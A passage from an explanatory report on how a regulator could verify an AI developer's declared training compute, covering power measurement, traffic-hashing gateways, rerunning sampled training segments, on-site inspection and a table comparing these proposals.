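Counters inside the chip are cheaper because they are already built in. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that such counters have identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but only 43% to 87% for the best-disguised workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this approach on 59 disguised training workloads. The counters can help a cloud company check its customers, but they don't help a regulator that doubts the company that made the chip.

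Nobody appears to have published similar power experiments on TPUs or Trainium. The physical principle is the same, but a TPU has a different power supply, and the power use of groups of TPUs may vary in a different pattern, so a regulator could not assume that the GPU results would apply. At best, power measurements could show that the chips were training something when the company had declared only inference. They could not identify the particular model.

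### Network traffic and repeated computations

A regulator could learn more by recording what goes in and out of a company's machines and later asking the company to account for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and timestamp all of a data centre's traffic. If the regulator later asked about a certain hour, the company would have to show that the work it declared matched the hashes. The regulator wouldn't need a permanent copy of users' messages, and the company couldn't later claim that the traffic had been different. The proposal is a schematic design, and nobody has reported using such a gateway in a commercial data centre.

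*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that it would be very difficult to tap the connections between an AI chip and its memory or neighbouring chips. Taps on the network cards and switches between servers would be easier but would reveal less. Google designed the links that join TPUs into a pod, so an outsider would probably need its help to record that traffic. Google could also bypass the taps with a hidden cable or a hard drive that someone carries out of the building.

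Recorded traffic is most useful when the regulator also repeats part of the declared computation. Developers save copies of a model throughout training. Suppose a developer hands over the program, the training data and 30,001 saved copies, which divide the run into 30,000 equal segments. The regulator picks 300 segments at random, reruns each from its starting copy and checks that it leads to the next copy. If the developer falsified at least 1% of the segments, the regulator has about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified segment, for the same reason as with the chips.

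Repeating 300 segments takes 1% as much computing as the original run. For the run of 10²⁶ operations, the regulator would need 100 chips for 29 days. The developer would also have to show the regulator its training data and model, or set up a secure site where the regulator could use them without taking them away.

The regulator would also want the same kind of chips that trained the model, since different chips round numbers slightly differently and these differences grow during training. For a model trained on TPUs, it would have to get the chips from Google. It could now put them in its own building, but they would still run Google's firmware. It might therefore repeat a few short segments of the training on another company's chips and allow for small differences in the results.

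A successful check shows that the declared work is real, but not whether the company did other work too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding up all the verified work and comparing it with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a second large run. The comparison is difficult because chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a developer might declare 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Chips also rarely reach their peak speed. In the example they sustain about a third of it, so a calculation based on peak speed would show room for two more runs of the same size. Measuring how long the declared work takes on the same kind of chip would help, because the regulator could then compare hours instead of theoretical operations.

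All of these checks depend on inspectors, who have to install the power meter, seal it against tampering, follow the cables and count the accelerators. Inspectors can also confirm where the chips are by visiting them, without relying on a location signal from Google's firmware. Unlike the network gateway, inspection needs no new technology, but it requires a legal right of entry and enough trained staff. It fails if the company has a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

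The table below matches the proposals to what a regulator might want to know. The customer column is the weakest, because the regulator would still need the cloud company's account records and a way to check them against bank payments or the customer's own books.

| Proposal | How much computing? | Where are the chips? | Who is the customer? | Which model ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published images and logs | Only if the published software counts it | No | No | Partly; the log identifies software, and a model only if the measurements cover it |
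| Independent verifier | Only if the attested program counts it | No | No | Partly; the token can identify the program |
| Second signature on firmware | Indirectly, by making false counters harder to install | Indirectly, by protecting firmware that reports location | No | No |
| Random chip inspection | Indirectly, by checking the circuits behind the counters | Only for the sampled chips, when the inspector collects them | No | No |
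| Power measurement | A rough estimate; can also detect undeclared training | Confirms a load at the metered site | No | The type of work, but not the model |
| Network taps | Helps to test the company's declaration | Confirms activity at the tapped site | Perhaps the addresses that sent requests | Yes for declared work, if the regulator can also repeat it |
| Repeating parts of a computation | Yes for declared work; other work needs a count of chips and hours | No | No | Yes, for declared work |
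| On-site inspection | An upper limit, from the number and type of chips | Yes, at sites the inspectors know about | Only through the company's records | No |
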